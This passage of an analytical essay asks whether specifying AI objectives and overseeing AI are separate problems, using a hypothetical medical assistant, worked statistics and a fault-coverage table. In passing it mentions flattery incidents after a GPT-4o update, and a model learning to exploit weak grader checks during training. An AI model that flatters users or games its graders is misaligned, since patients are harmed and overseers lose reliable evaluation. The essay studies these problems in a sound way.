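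Jha and colleagues describe three meanings of "aligned" that matter for both specifying objectives and overseeing AI. The word can mean that a system reliably does its task, that it doesn't make harmful social trends worse, or that it doesn't pursue harmful ends beyond human control. A recommendation system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended is aligned in the first sense, but if it makes users addicted, it isn't aligned in the second. Somebody has to say which of these they mean before an evaluator can check whether a system is aligned.

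Jha and colleagues also observe that developers can't list every behaviour they don't want. Checking that a system performs a fixed task well is often easier than checking that it avoids every way of going wrong. The medical rubrics reflected the same difficulty.

### Perfect checking with an objective missing

Two thought experiments can separate specifying objectives from overseeing AI more cleanly than the surveys do. In the first, the company behind the medical assistant has a machine that correctly answers any question about the effects of a reply, including those months later. The company asks it to score each reply on correctness, completeness, relevance, brevity and whether the advice itself is safe, then adds up the scores.

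Suppose the assistant can answer the man with swollen ankles calmly or alarmingly. The alarming reply scores 9 for completeness and the calm one 8, and they tie on everything else. Of patients who read the alarming reply, 30% stop their treatment, compared with 5% of those who read the calm one. The assistant could report both percentages, but nobody asks for them, so training favours the alarming reply. In the terms of the Singapore Consensus, the system passes verification but fails validation.

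A supporter of the one-problem view can reply that the company used its machine badly. The company should have shown a clinician everything that followed from each reply and asked which was better. The clinician would have seen that more patients stopped their tablets after the other reply, and would have chosen the calm one without needing a list. The thought experiment shows that correct answers to fixed questions are not enough, but it leaves open whether showing someone the full outcome and asking an open question would be.

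That stronger kind of checking is also difficult, because a full account of six months of a patient's life is too long to read. Someone has to decide what goes into a summary, which is very close to choosing objectives. If the summary leaves out whether the patient still takes his tablets, the clinician can't take that into account.

Some harms, such as antibiotic resistance, appear only across a population, so even a full view of one patient would not reveal them. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving a system some feedback on its decisions in aggregate. This could help once someone knows what to aggregate.

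The judge's preferences may also be unstable. A patient may prefer the reassuring reply on the day he reads it but a more forceful one after a stroke. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes human preferences as changing, dependent on context and sometimes contradictory. Casper and Mindermann add that it is unclear how to define a person's true goals when their preferences are incomplete or easily influenced. Even the values that a fully informed judge supplies would therefore depend on when and how someone asks.

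### A complete list with no means of checking

Now suppose the company has a complete list of objectives with the right weights, but can't measure any of them. In the notation used earlier, the set $M$ of rewarded objectives is empty, so every reply earns the same reward and the list has no effect on training.

In a more realistic version, the company can measure everything except the patient's later health. It could leave that term out of the reward function, use a stand-in such as whether the patient says he plans to keep taking his tablets, or restrain the system, but none of these would achieve what the list describes.

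The company might instead put the whole list into the model's instructions. Skalse counts prompting as a way to get a system to do what people want, and a capable model might be quite good at following instructions to protect the patient's later health. But the company couldn't tell whether the model had followed them, and training couldn't reinforce the replies that succeeded.

The list is still useful because it shows the company what it is failing to measure. Without the list, the company might never think to telephone a sample of patients six months later, or to ask clinicians which features of a reply tend to make people abandon treatment.

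### Finding the missing objective

Specification and oversight can therefore fail independently, but that doesn't mean separate groups can work on them independently. When designers leave out an objective, it is usually because nobody thought of it until something went wrong, not because they decided it didn't matter. OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery until the GPT-4o update showed the need for one. Casper and Mindermann attribute incidents involving flattery, psychosis and suicide among users to failures of specification and validation. They also say that analyzing such incidents has improved how developers write specifications.

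Noticing an unexpected harm differs from scoring replies during training. A grader quickly answers the same questions millions of times. The person who discovers a missing objective usually has an open-ended question, more time, and evidence from after the system's release.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm. Suppose one reply in 2,000 contains advice that any clinician would find shocking, though no criterion covers it. A clinician who reads 6,000 random replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply, without needing to know beforehand what to look for. At five minutes per reply, the reading takes 500 hours, which is expensive but possible.

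Suppose instead that a new version of the assistant suggests antibiotics in 21% of relevant replies, up from 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary significance test, researchers would need roughly 26,000 replies from each version, and they would already have to be counting antibiotic suggestions. Unlike in the first case, where oversight reveals an objective, someone has to name the objective here before oversight can reveal the harm.

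Designers can also find some omissions without waiting for harm. Knox and colleagues found what driving rewards lacked by comparing them with a list of things that matter on the road. Clinicians have long known that patients stop taking tablets, and could tell the company so before training begins. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends searching for behaviour that would satisfy the specification and still be unacceptable. These methods should work best where people have long experience of what goes wrong, as in medicine and driving. They help less with new effects, such as those of confiding in a chatbot every day for years.

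Written objectives may become more important as AI systems replace humans in overseeing AI. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. A clinician checking a reply's facts may also notice that its tone is frightening. An AI grader that marks a list of criteria may not report this unless a criterion mentions tone or the developer has asked for other concerns. Each time a company replaces a human's judgement with a grader's, it loses some chance of discovering such problems by accident. It then has to write down more of its objectives or show that the grader has learned to take the unwritten ones into account.

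### Dividing and judging the research

If specification and oversight are one problem, the natural measure of progress is how closely an assisted evaluator's overall verdict matches that of someone with far more time and information. For the medical assistant, researchers could ask lay raters which of two replies is better, without naming any criteria, and compare their choices with those of clinicians who have seen how the patients fared six months later. A debate experiment in which judges decide only whether a claim is true would measure part of this. Organising research this way risks leaving nobody responsible for people whose judgements the company never collects.

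If specifying objectives and overseeing AI are separate problems, each can have its own tests. Researchers can judge a specification by optimising it in a simulation where every score is exact, then asking whether people accept the result. They can judge an oversight method by its accuracy on criteria that someone else has fixed. Separate tests make a failure easier to diagnose, but both groups can report success even if patients who use the resulting system stop taking their tablets. The specification group may write objectives that nobody can measure, such as "good for the patient", while the oversight group gets very good at checking for less important things, such as disclaimers.

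Researchers also need a joint measure, as a small calculation shows. Suppose people have ten objectives and faults are equally common on each. Suppose also that the company's list covers eight of them, and its graders catch 90% of the faults on those eight.

| Change | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Perfect graders, same list | 80% |
| Two missing objectives added, with graders that catch half of the faults on them | 82% |

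In this example, adding two badly measured objectives does more good than perfecting the graders, although a test of grader accuracy alone would show a drop from 90% to 82%. The model might later learn to exploit the weak new checks during training, so the advantage might not last. With other numbers, perfecting the graders could do more good, but neither group could find this out from its own test.

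Jha and colleagues recommend that major conferences create separate submission tracks and groups of reviewers for the different meanings of alignment. They cite a 2025 study which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own communities. Separate tracks would give papers reviewers with more expertise, but Jha and colleagues make the suggestion cautiously because they don't want their three categories to seem final. Separate tracks for specification and oversight would suit Skalse's theorems about distances between rewards, which need no evaluators, and experiments on debates with known answers, which need no new objectives. They would suit the search for missing objectives much less well, because that work needs both people who can recognise an unexpected harm and people who can turn it into a term in the reward.

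The case for treating specification and oversight as separate problems is strongest on whose objectives count, because better checking can't answer that question and the main proposal for treating them as one problem doesn't address it. The case for joint work is stronger when it comes to finding objectives that a reward omits. Researchers could test joint work directly by leaving one objective out of both the reward and the evaluators' instructions, training a model until it does worse on that objective, and measuring how long the evaluators take to notice and whether the developers' fix restores performance on it.
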